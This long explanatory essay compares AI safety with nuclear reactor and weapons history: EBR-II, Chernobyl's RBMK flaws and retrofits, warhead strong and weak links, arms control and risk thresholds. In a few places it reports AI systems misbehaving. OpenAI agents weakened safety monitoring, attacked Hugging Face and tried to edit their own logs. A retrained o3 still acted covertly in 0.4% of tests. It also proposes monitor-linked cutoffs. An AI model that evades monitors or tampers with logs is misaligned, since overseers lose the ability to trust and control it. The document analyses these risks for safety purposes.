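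In EBR-II, the heating that comes with full power uses up 0.30β of reactivity. Each degree Fahrenheit of extra heat in the incoming sodium takes away another 0.004β. So when heat can't leave the pool, the power should fall to zero after the sodium has warmed by

0.30 ÷ 0.004 = 75 °F, or about 42 °C,

which is about what the engineers observed.

The metal fuel mattered because it conducts heat well, so it doesn't get much hotter than the sodium. Fuel adds some reactivity as it cools. Oxide fuel, which most reactors use, runs much hotter and would add more reactivity as it cooled, so the reactor would settle at a higher temperature.

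The tests showed only that EBR-II could survive particular accidents under controlled conditions. Planchon and colleagues kept a special scram ready in case the core overheated. They also cut power to the motors that moved the control rods, because their analysis showed that withdrawing a rod by mistake could overpower the natural feedback. The pumps had to slow down gradually, over 95 to 300 seconds, and a sudden stop from high power would have required a scram. The design also trades one hazard for another, because sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water.

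The engineers had been running heat and flow tests since 1974. They began the loss-of-flow tests at 17% power, compared each measurement with a prediction, and made sure they understood any difference before going further. Nobody can yet test an AI design this way, because no theory predicts a trained network's behavior as precisely as the engineers' theory predicted the temperature of sodium.

Till (1987), in *The Integral Fast Reactor*, drew attention to the contrast with Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded 23 days later.

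### What was wrong with the RBMK

In a light-water reactor, steam bubbles slow the chain reaction, because steam is a poor moderator. In an RBMK, graphite does most of the moderating and the water mainly absorbs neutrons. If the water boils, it absorbs fewer, so the reaction speeds up, produces more heat and boils more water.

The strength of this effect depends on the fuel and on the number of absorbers in the core. By the IAEA's figures, losing all the water would lower reactivity by about 2β with fresh fuel but raise it by 4β to 5β in normal long-term operation. The designers had calculated that the reactor would shut itself down if all its water turned to steam. The Soviet commission traced the high positive values to a wish to get more energy from each load of fuel, a familiar trade-off of some safety for lower cost.

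The control rods had a separate fault. A length of graphite hung beneath the neutron-absorbing part of each rod, and when the rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay below the graphite. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully, and as they came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the start of an emergency shutdown could increase the reaction in the bottom of the core.

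Engineers discovered the fault in 1983, when they started up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised changes but did not make them. According to the IAEA, many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

They arose at Chernobyl's Unit 4 on 26 April 1986, during a test of the backup power supply. The operators could not hold the reactor at the planned power and continued the test at a much lower level. They had withdrawn nearly all the control rods, partly to compensate for xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons. When the pumps slowed, more of the cooling water boiled. Somebody then pressed the shutdown button, and within seconds the power rose far beyond what the fuel could withstand.

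The operators also had poor information. The number of rods effectively in the core was critical to safety, but the computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, and the equipment was about 50 metres from the control desk. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods, but the true figure was about 6 to 8. The operators didn't know how much having so few rods strengthened the effect of steam.

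In 1986, Soviet officials blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the operators, and the IAEA's advisers largely agreed. By 1992, the advisers had shifted much of the responsibility to the reactor's design, although they still considered several of the operators' decisions very poor. They could not say for certain what started the power surge, but thought the control rods probably played a decisive part. If an investigation blames only the operators, a design fault can remain in every other reactor of the same type.

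### Repairing a flawed design

The Soviet Union kept its other RBMKs and modified them. The figures below come from the IAEA and the Soviet expert reports it reprinted, except the earlier rod margin, which comes from the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*.

| Feature | Before the accident | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of steam on reactivity | about +5β | about +1β |
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2.0% | 2.4% |
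| Extra fixed absorbers | operators removed them as the fuel aged | 80–90 |
| Rods effectively in the core during steady operation | 26–30 | 43–48 |
| Time to insert the control rods fully | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Separate fast shutdown system | none | 24 rods, which remove over 2β in under 2.5 seconds |
| Water below a raised control rod | 1.25 metres | new rods leave no such column |
| Lowest power for steady operation | no limit | 700 megawatts of heat |

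Fixed absorbers weaken the effect of steam, and richer fuel makes up for the neutrons they absorb. Before the accident, with 15 rods effectively in the core, an emergency shutdown removed less than 1β of reactivity in its first six seconds. With only seven rods, a shutdown added reactivity for the first eight seconds. After the changes, a reactor that lost its water would gain about 1β, while the fast shutdown system could remove about 2β in under 2.5 seconds.

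The IAEA's advisers were careful to write that they had "been told" of these improvements. *The Characteristics of the RBMK Core* (Afanasieva, Burlakov et al., 1993) also describes added absorbers and modified rods, but Burlakov worked at the institute that had supervised the scientific work on the reactor, so this is not independent confirmation. Better evidence comes from tests at two plants in 1987 and 1988, in which the fast shutdown system matched its design figures.

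The richer fuel used in the retrofits would make the plants less economical to run, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. The IAEA also warned that operators could lose the safety benefit by running each load of the richer fuel for longer. AI companies face a similar temptation when better monitoring lets them give agents more freedom, because the added freedom can offset the safety gained from the monitoring.

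The retrofits reduced the hazard without removing it, because steam still speeds up the reaction, though much less. Six of the oldest units also lacked reinforced, leak-tight compartments to contain radioactive material after a large pipe burst, so their operators had to concentrate on preventing such a burst.

The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, gives the fate of all 17 completed units.

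| Plant | Closed | Listed as operating, with planned closing year |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, Ukraine | Unit 4 (destroyed 1986), 2 (1991), 1 (1996), 3 (2000) | none |
| Ignalina, Lithuania | 1 (2004), 2 (2009) | none |
| Leningrad, Russia | 1 (2018), 2 (2020) | 3 (2025), 4 (2026) |
| Kursk, Russia | 1 (2021) | 2 (2024), 3 (2029), 4 (2031) |
| Smolensk, Russia | none | 1 (2028), 2 (2030), 3 (2050) |

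By these dates, RBMKs had run for about 80 reactor-years before the disaster, and they ran for more than 450 between the disaster and the end of 2023 without another like it. One accident isn't enough to estimate the old rate well. If the rate was one disaster in 80 reactor-years, the chance of such a record without any improvement would be e^(−450/80), or about 0.4%, but if it was one in 400, the chance would be about 32%. The physics is therefore better evidence that the retrofits worked than the safety record is.

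The RBMK is strong evidence that engineers can make a flawed reactor design much safer after building it. They could do so because they knew exactly what was wrong, and could point to the column of water under the control rod and calculate the effect of removing it. Developers who reduce deception in an AI model usually can't tell whether they have removed its cause, as replacing the rod would, or only made it less likely to appear, as telling operators not to raise the rod too far would.

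### Estimating the chance of a meltdown

Engineers estimate a reactor's safety by its core-damage frequency, the chance per year that the fuel overheats and is seriously damaged. They list possible faults, estimate how often each occurs, and multiply that frequency by the chance that the safety systems fail to stop the fault.

A major American study in 1975 put the figure at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In the early 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a goal of at most 1 in 10,000, and Weinberg and colleagues judged that all the commercial reactor types they examined met it. International advisers later suggested 1 in 100,000 as a target for new plants. The estimate for the AP1000 is about 1 in 2 million. By these estimates, a new reactor can be about 100 times safer than a typical one from the 1970s.

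In March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami of about 14 metres then flooded it. The plant's owner had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. The water disabled most of the backup generators and the equipment that distributed their power, and three reactors melted down. Safety studies of Japanese plants had focused on faults that began inside the plants, so their estimates hardly covered this danger.

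If each reactor had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage in a given year, the chance that three particular reactors would all melt down that year would be one in a trillion. Those figures did not apply because the flood disabled the reactors' cooling together, an unusually clear case of common-cause failure.

By then, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, we would expect one or two damaged cores. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima account for five. Five cores are too few to measure the true rate, and the reactors varied greatly, but the count does not suggest that the early estimates were too pessimistic.

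Very low risk estimates are especially sensitive to omissions. Suppose the calculated risk is 1 in 2 million a year, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis leaves out a hazard that would damage the core once in 10,000 years. The omission adds 1 in a million, so the total risk is three times the calculated figure. Making the safety systems in the analysis more reliable would hardly help. The same caution applies to any tiny probability derived from the theorem about Scientist AI.

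### Chernobyl and high-reliability engineering

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares use Chernobyl to explain why they expect AI alignment to be so hard. A nuclear chain reaction feeds on itself and can grow faster than people can respond. Only a narrow margin separates a useful reactor from an exploding one, and complications inside the core can mislead the operators. They think advanced AI will have similar problems, and that its developers understand it far less well than Soviet engineers understood reactors.

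The comparison of knowledge is persuasive, but the comparison of margins is less so, because β is a measured threshold and nobody has found a similar threshold at which control of AI is lost. It is also uncertain whether AI systems will improve themselves quickly enough to resemble a chain reaction. Chernobyl supports a less pessimistic argument equally well, since engineers had found one of the fatal faults more than two years before the accident and could have fixed it.

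In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, AGI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asks what AI developers could borrow from engineers whose products have to work. Byrnes spent six years as a physicist at a firm where colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe. He was responding to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called rejecting other fields' safety practices an extremely stupid mistake. Achiam wanted a specification hundreds of pages long, with acceptable error rates for each use.

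As Byrnes describes these practices, engineers know exactly what the product should do and the conditions it will face. Their models connect the tolerances of each part to the performance of the whole. They design tests to produce plenty of measurements, because a mismatch with the models may reveal something they have missed, even when the product passes. They build the product with great care, in an organisation that investigates near misses.

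Byrnes thinks the method fails at the specification step. Suppose somebody wants an AGI to found and run a company as successfully as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. An AGI would be valuable because it could do things its developers had not thought of.

Byrnes still considers these practices the bare minimum for a task that has to succeed on the first critical try. The probe's sensor had to work the first time it was exposed to the real solar atmosphere, and Byrnes, like Yudkowsky, expects AGI to face a first critical try too. He admits that he doesn't know how to apply the practices to AGI, and suspects that the specification would have to describe an AGI's motives instead of its actions.

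One objection is that developers only need to specify what an AGI must not do. Byrnes replies that a capable system would find loopholes in any list it followed to the letter, while a system that reliably followed the spirit of the rules would need only one rule against doing bad things.

That reply seems too strong. Anthropic's results with documents about its constitution suggest that a long text can help a model learn the spirit of the rules, even if the text can't list every case. Even with this improvement, the model was still far less reliable than engineers expect a missile guidance system to be.

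A commenter suggested aiming for high reliability on narrower tasks, such as making a model resist a certain kind of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. The comparison is fair for an AGI that runs a company for years, but weaker for the systems that companies deploy today, because developers can restrict the conditions in which those systems operate as well as improve the model. For example, they can specify which computers an agent may contact and test that limit separately from the model.

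Another commenter proposed having many copies of an AGI check each other, as engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts. But copies of one model would probably fail together, just as one flood can disable several reactors behind the same sea wall.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Reactor engineers had well-tested equations to start from, which AI developers do not, and they still made serious mistakes. Soviet analysts later simulated the start of the Chernobyl accident with three computer models, in which the power surged to about 3.5, 9 and 80 times its starting level. None of the models reproduced how quickly the power had risen, but all three predicted that the modified reactor would shut down fast enough.

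A reactor's purpose is also much simpler. It should produce heat and keep radioactive material inside, and engineers can measure both. A narrow AI system's purpose can be almost as clear, but a general agent's can't, so Byrnes's objection becomes more serious as companies give agents broader work.

Soviet engineers designed the RBMK in the mid-1960s, and the first unit produced power in 1973. AI companies release new models several times a year, so they have less time to find a fault before millions of people use the system. But they can update every copy of a model they host within days, while refitting a fleet of reactors takes years. A quick repair helps only if somebody decides to make it, and the RBMK's designers did nothing about the rods for more than two years.

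After nuclear accidents, people have been able to investigate and change other reactors, but they have often failed to learn. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had already revealed weaknesses in the RBMK, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know its cause. People have also been able to investigate AI failures so far, and companies that share the details give others a chance to fix the same fault. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no one would survive the worst AI failures, the RBMK's later record is little reassurance.

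Nuclear safety depends as much on the regulator as on the engineering. Until 1984, the Soviet body that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the RBMK's design. The reactor was approved although it broke many of the country's own rules, and the documents did not list the violations. The IAEA concluded that safety requires an independent regulator strong enough to resist pressure for production. In the United States, a company needs a federal licence to operate a power reactor but not to train or release an AI model. Russell wants AI regulators to set a numerical limit on risk, as nuclear regulators do, but a limit has little force unless somebody can refuse permission for systems that exceed it.

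Outside pressure can also force an owner to close a system it would rather keep. Lithuania had refitted its two reactors at Ignalina, and one of them had safety features beyond those of most other RBMKs. Lithuania shut both early because the European Union made their closure a condition of membership.

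## What does the history of nuclear weapons control show?

The owner of a nuclear weapon wants it to be able to explode, so engineers can't remove the hazard as they might with a reactor. They can only try to prevent accidental explosions. Governments have had the separate problem of keeping one another from building such weapons or using them on purpose. Both engineers and governments had to choose between starting over and improving what already existed.

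### Always and never

A warhead must work whenever the president orders its use and must never go off in any other circumstances. According to Sandia Lab News, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops most of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, certify that warheads meet both requirements. The two requirements conflict because a switch that blocks a stray electrical signal may also block the real one, and crews who expect to fire within minutes don't want extra steps.

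Early bombs were very safe in one respect, because crews kept the plutonium or uranium apart from the high explosive that would compress it, and inserted it only when they armed the bomb. In the late 1950s the US armed forces began to use sealed weapons with everything already inside, so that bombers on constant alert would be ready at once. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) cites a history by R. N. Brodie of Sandia, who wrote that the old separation had made weapons safe in a "visible and almost absolute manner". The armed forces had given up this inherent safety for speed, and engineers had to compensate with switches and procedures.

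On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) puts the possible blast at 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both bombs' arming switches were on "safe", but the break-up pulled out safety pins that someone would normally have to remove. One bomb's parachute opened, and its arming sequence ran until only the switch prevented an explosion. The other bomb fell freely, and the impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts it needed to detonate.

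The same type of switch had failed in other incidents. The crash had also defeated several precautions at once, which is a common-cause failure.

### The 1968 criteria

Another B-52 with hydrogen bombs on board crashed in Greenland in January 1968 and scattered plutonium. That spring Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, set numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reprints them:

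- In normal storage and handling, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In a crash, fire or other abnormal situation, it must not exceed one in a million per accident.
- If the high explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

Sandia's engineers responded with a new safety system, which enclosed the parts that fire the weapon behind a barrier with two electrical gates, called strong links. One gate opens only in response to a coded signal from the operator, and the other only in response to motion typical of the weapon's flight. They also added a weak link, a part the weapon needs to detonate but which fails at a lower temperature than the gates. A fire should therefore disable the weapon before the heat can open the gates.

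The engineers estimated that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000, so both would fail in fewer than one in a million if their failures were independent. The links respond to very different signals, which helps make their failures independent.

AI developers could use a similar weak link, such as a mechanism that automatically cuts off an agent's access to outside computers whenever its monitor stops working. That might have limited what OpenAI's agents could do after they weakened the company's safety monitoring. It would be less reliable than a weak link in a warhead, because an agent, unlike a warhead, might look for ways around its safeguards.

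### Peurifoy's campaign

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973. After reading the accident reports, he required the new safety system in every new design and recommended upgrades to the weapons already in service. In 1974 he and his superior, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission about their concerns, so officials could no longer claim to be unaware of them.

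Opponents at Sandia objected that retrofitting existing weapons would take money from research and imply that the laboratory had made mistakes. They also pointed out that newer weapons would eventually replace the old ones, so the prospect of a better design became a reason to leave existing weapons as they were. Work on an ideal safe design for AI could have the same effect if companies used it as an excuse to postpone repairs to deployed systems.

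According to the National Security Archive, a 1970s safety review found that engineers couldn't predict how likely nuclear weapons were to detonate in certain accidents, or even show how unsafe a weapon was. Senior officials reasoned that since no accidental detonation had occurred, they could do more studies and improve the stockpile gradually.

The record only weakly supported that conclusion. Between 1950 and 1968, American weapons were in at least 31 serious accidents without a nuclear explosion. Even if each accident had carried a 1% risk of one, which is 10,000 times the limit set in 1968, the chance of no explosion in all 31 would have been 0.99³¹, or about 73%. AI companies also can't infer much from the absence of a catastrophe so far.

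Peurifoy kept pushing for safer weapons for another 15 years. He refused to approve new weapons without the safety system, and his colleague Stan Spray showed burnt circuit boards to more than 5,000 people to explain what a fire could do. In 1980 a B-52 caught fire at a base in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from its nuclear missiles. The government did not begin modifying older weapons until 1984, although engineers had identified the necessary improvements in 1973.

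The breakthrough came partly by luck. In 1989 Senator John Glenn visited Sandia, heard a half-hour briefing from Peurifoy and took the matter to the energy secretary. The following May, Energy Department officials told a Senate committee that all the weapons were now safe, but testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut this, according to *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (Los Angeles Times, 1990). In June the defense secretary took the SRAM-A missile, one of the most worrying weapons, off bombers on alert.

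### The Drell panel

In December 1990 three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, reported to the House Armed Services Committee. They found that 52% of American nuclear weapons had the modern system for preventing accidental detonation. Only 25% had insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely to go off in a fire or crash and scatter plutonium. Better computer models had also shown that the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater for some warheads than experts had believed.

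Insensitive explosive has only about two thirds of the energy of the conventional kind, pound for pound. To use it in the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles, the Navy would have had to carry seven warheads per missile instead of eight, give up about 10% of the missile's range, or accept a somewhat smaller yield. In 1983 officials chose conventional explosive. They judged the safety benefit minor because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places. The loss of performance resembles an alignment tax, and officials rejected it even though it was modest.

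The panel also criticised how the government checked safety. The military service that would use a weapon always chaired the groups that reviewed it, and most of the members reported to that service. The panel wanted independent red teams that could take a dispute to the secretaries of defense and energy. It wanted the people responsible for a weapon to prove it was safe, instead of relying on a lack of evidence that it was unsafe. Miles Brundage later raised the same issue about the burden of proof for OpenAI's releases.

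Drell and his colleagues wanted both to retrofit existing weapons with the available safety features and to have the laboratories compete to design new warheads that were as safe as physically possible. They called such warheads "provably safe". Officials would then decide whether the loss of range or yield was acceptable. One idea was to keep the plutonium in a hardened capsule, away from the explosive, until someone armed the weapon. That would have restored the separation that the armed forces gave up in the 1950s.

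The panel put "provably safe" in quotation marks because its members thought it impossible to confirm a one-in-a-million risk for every possible accident. They recommended finding and removing the largest sources of risk.

The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* concludes that most of the panel's concerns had been dealt with by the mid-1990s, partly because the armed forces had retired many older weapons. Companies can likewise withdraw an AI model that they can't make safe, even if they have no ideal replacement.

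### A new warhead or an old one?

The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. It has since kept its warheads in service through life extension, in which engineers replace ageing parts with nearly identical ones. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, worried that these small changes would add up until nobody could be sure the weapons still worked. In 2004 Congress started the Reliable Replacement Warhead programme, which was supposed to produce a new warhead without a nuclear test.

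The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads* explains why modified old warheads could not meet all of the programme's goals. Cold War designers had wanted the most explosive power per pound, so some warheads met their requirements by only a small margin. Engineers could not add major safety features to these warheads and still be confident that they would work. A new warhead could have wider margins, and its planners put safety first. But no one would ever have detonated one, whereas the old designs were based on weapons that had passed nuclear tests.

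JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the plan in 2007. According to the Arms Control Association, it concluded that "certification is not yet assured". The NNSA said that the warhead could be certified with further experiments and peer review. Lewis (2007), in *JASON Questions RRW*, objected that the same defence could be made of a failed design such as the Hindenburg, which would presumably also have been fine with enough enhancements. Congress then refused to fund the programme for two years running, and Lewis called it "effectively dead" in *After the Reliable Replacement Warhead*.

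The case for replacing the warheads soon looked even weaker. JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP) Executive Summary* (2009) found no evidence that accumulated changes had made the warheads riskier to certify, and concluded that life extension could keep them working for decades. Sandia National Laboratories objected that the finding did not apply to non-nuclear parts. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reported some gradual changes in the plutonium, but none that cast doubt on the weapons' current performance.

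Life extension has done less for safety. JASON's scientists also found in 2009 that engineers could build certain safety and security features into missile warheads only by reusing parts from other warheads or by designing replacements. The NNSA finished upgrading the W88 warhead in 2025 and gave it fresh conventional explosive, the type that the Drell panel had questioned 35 years earlier. The original reason for choosing that type had largely gone by then, because each missile carries only four or five warheads, as Physics Today's *Take your pick* points out.

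The W93, a new submarine warhead, will probably use insensitive explosive. It will likely arrive in the mid-2030s, according to Spivey (2025) in *Full ahead for the W93*. Its designers are using previously tested nuclear components, so they can change the design without losing all the old test evidence. Peurifoy campaigned for retrofits for a long time, but he strongly criticised life extensions that moved weapons further from their tested designs, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico.

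The preference for a tested design carries over only partly to AI. Companies replace their models within months, so no model builds up decades of evidence that developers would lose by switching to a new design. Researchers can also run a new AI design in a laboratory, whereas the designers of the replacement warhead could not detonate it. If LawZero builds a Scientist AI, it can therefore run the system to collect evidence, but it still can't safely test how the system would behave with a real chance to cause a catastrophe.

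### The Baruch Plan

All this work made weapons less likely to explode by accident, but it did nothing to stop governments from building more of them or using them deliberately.

In 1946 the United States proposed putting all nuclear technology under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the plan to a group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The experts thought inspections would not be enough, because governments could misuse facilities they owned. A United Nations authority would therefore own the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still build power stations with the authority's permission, and the United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

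Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States in the talks, made the plan tougher. He wanted to remove the Security Council veto in atomic matters and to punish violators swiftly, possibly with nuclear weapons. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The Soviet Union proposed instead to keep the veto and to destroy all atomic bombs, which only the United States then had, within three months of a treaty taking effect.

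Each government was asking the other to give something up first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could have learnt about Soviet uranium, then abandoned the plan and kept its bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before it had any assurance that nobody else was building a bomb. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The combined American and Soviet arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

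Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret weapons programme would also have learnt military secrets that Stalin would never have revealed. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little need to compromise. Baruch made the veto a central issue, but it hardly mattered, since countries could respond to a serious violation whatever the Security Council decided.

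### The partial measures

Governments then adopted a series of more limited measures.

| Measure | What it restricted | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | Diversion of civilian nuclear material to weapons, which its inspectors look for | The nuclear powers' own arsenals |
| Test ban, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space | Underground tests |
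| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | The weapons of five recognised powers, which promised to negotiate disarmament but set no date |

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave the best-known argument for this approach in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They expected hostile countries to keep nuclear weapons for a long time, but thought enemies still shared an interest in avoiding a war that neither wanted. They defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that made war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for.

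On this view, the number of weapons matters less than whether they give either country a reason to strike first. If both countries' missiles could survive an attack, neither country would gain much by starting a war or have to fire on an uncertain warning. Two countries with many missiles hidden in submarines might therefore be safer than two with a few missiles in the open.

Partial limits are also easier to check. If two countries may keep 1,000 warheads each and one secretly keeps 20 more, its arsenal is 2% larger than the other's. If both have promised to give up all their warheads, a country that secretly keeps 20 is the only one of the two with nuclear weapons. Complete disarmament therefore requires far better inspection.

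Advocates of disarmament replied that partial control would make a dangerous arsenal permanent. Alva Myrdal, who negotiated for Sweden, argued in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976) that the superpowers used modest agreements to look responsible while they kept building weapons. The 1963 test ban supports this view. It ended most radioactive fallout, which had alarmed the public, but the United States carried out more tests after the ban than before it.

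The later record is mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since alliances and cost also discouraged countries from building a bomb. The world had nearly 40,000 warheads when the treaty opened for signature, about 70,000 in 1986 and roughly 12,000 now. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* credits the American-Soviet arms talks of the 1970s with preparing the way for later cuts, though the talks themselves did little to reduce arsenals.

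So partial control did not keep arsenals at their Cold War size. But Myrdal was partly right to worry about permanence, since none of the five recognised nuclear powers has disarmed. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Still, partial control did harm only if it prevented something better, and the talks of 1946 suggest that complete control was not available.

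### What Zaidi and Dafoe take from 1946

The failure of the Baruch Plan is a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe don't treat it as proof that international control of AI is impossible. They think how people behaved during the talks is more informative than the result. Their most hopeful finding is that a proposal that would normally look naive can become official policy when a new technology frightens people and ordinary politics seems to have failed.

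Government support for international control can be shallow. Baruch's team wanted control only on terms that required the United States to give up little, and the Soviet government took part mainly for propaganda and information. Domestic politics also interfered. President Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, and scientists who supported international control spent much of 1946 fighting over a domestic atomic energy law. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that experts can influence policy but need political skill, and that governments tend to improvise without a clear plan.

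AI researchers have made both complete and partial proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty that would hold back superintelligence until people can develop it safely. Like the 1946 plan, it would take effect in stages, and it includes ways to locate and monitor AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers institutions modelled on the partial measures. *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a single international monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

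Schelling and Halperin's reasoning applies less well to AI than to warheads. Once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, more warheads add little, so it can accept a limit without losing much. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which more capable AI stops being useful. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Governments would probably agree more easily to measures that don't require giving up much advantage, such as warning one another about accidents.

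### Safe technology in dangerous hands

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Stephen Casper considers the technical problem of "nuclear alignment" virtually solved, because reactors reliably produce energy and bombs reliably destroy cities when their users want them to. People are still in danger because of what governments might decide to do.

Casper thinks AI safety researchers make a similar mistake when they focus on getting systems to do what their operators want. An aligned system is safe only if its operators are responsible and no wider social process causes harm. He expects powerful AI to spread, so some developers will be malicious or reckless. He also warns that better alignment can make misuse more effective and speed up AI development. He would prioritize government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters.

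This objection applies to ideal safe designs as well as to work on current models. Even if Bengio's team succeeded completely, a company could use the honest Predictor to plan something harmful, or run an ordinary agent without it.

Casper goes too far when he suggests, in a reply to a commenter, that alignment is more likely than not already good enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and tried to edit their own logs were not doing what OpenAI wanted. The commenter compared alignment research to the protective technology used in the highest-security biological laboratories. Some scientists study dangerous viruses without that technology, but that is a reason to make it cheaper and persuade people to use it, not to stop developing it. Casper agreed that such protections should exist, but said leading companies give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies.

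Another commenter doubted that the challenge would be never-ending, because systems much more intelligent than people might solve many problems of cooperation and limit the critical period to a few decades at most. Casper was wary of this reasoning because people could use it to justify giving a small group enormous power. The nuclear record supports him on one point, since warheads became much safer after 1990 but their owners still decide whether to use them.

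### Copies and repairs

Governments own all nuclear warheads, and the warheads are few enough to count. Private companies develop most AI and sell it to millions of people, so a treaty between governments would have to bind many more organisations. An AI model is also a file that somebody can copy, so an inspector who finds one copy learns little about how many others exist.

Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. CyberScoop reports that data and algorithms are essentially impossible to control, but only a handful of companies make the necessary chips. Chips are therefore AI's closest equivalent to uranium. Inspectors could use them to look for large training runs, but would have much more trouble tracking a model once it is trained.

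The NNSA took four years to get from the first upgraded W88 warhead to the last. An AI company can make repairs much faster, but only to the copies of a model that it hosts itself. Once the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers set by training, anyone can keep a copy. If researchers later find a dangerous fault, each person with a copy decides whether to install the repair, and someone who wants to exploit the fault will not install it.

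## What must be shown before an AI system counts as safe enough?

Since 1968, designers of American warheads have had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion below limits that an official set in advance. AI developers have no such limit, and each company decides how much evidence it needs before it releases a model. That choice can settle whether safety work should target deployed systems or an ideal design before anyone has compared the two.

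The retrained o3 still acted covertly in 0.4% of tests. It passes if a model only has to do better than the one before it, but so does almost any retrofit that improves a test score. If covert actions have to be rarer than one in a million, its rate is 4,000 times too high, and nobody knows how to train a current model that would pass. A strict enough standard therefore rules out the current paradigm even if nobody has shown that another design is better.

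The strict standard would, for now, exclude ideal safe designs too. The safety theorem for Scientist AI depends on two quantities that nobody can calculate for a real system, so LawZero, like OpenAI, could not prove a risk as low as one in a million. The standard would therefore amount to a near-term ban on powerful general AI. Later, it might reward designs whose safety people can argue for, because only those would have a chance of approval.

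### Russell's threshold

Stuart Russell wants developers to show, before they deploy a system, that the risk of losing control of it is below a fixed threshold. In an interview in Munich, he used nuclear power as his model, according to The New World's *Germansplaining*. People accept a one-in-a-million annual risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards. For human extinction, Russell suggested a limit of about one in 100 million.

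The limit for extinction is lower because the harm is greater. With about eight billion people alive, a yearly risk of one in 100 million means 80 expected deaths a year, while one in a million would mean 8,000. Anyone who also counts future generations would want an even lower limit. NDTV reports that Russell has asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. A system that can only do minor harm would then face a looser limit.

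His figures vary. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he put the acceptable risk of a meltdown at one in ten million a year. Even one in a million is a strict limit, since the American regulator's goal for reactors in the early 1980s was one in 10,000.

Russell also said in Munich that some chief executives of AI companies put the risk of extinction closer to one in ten, which he called too high by a factor of ten million. This compares a total risk with what seems to be a yearly limit. A 10% risk spread evenly over 20 years would be about 0.5% a year, which would reduce the factor to 500,000. The executives are also guessing, but no reasonable correction would bring their guesses near his limit.

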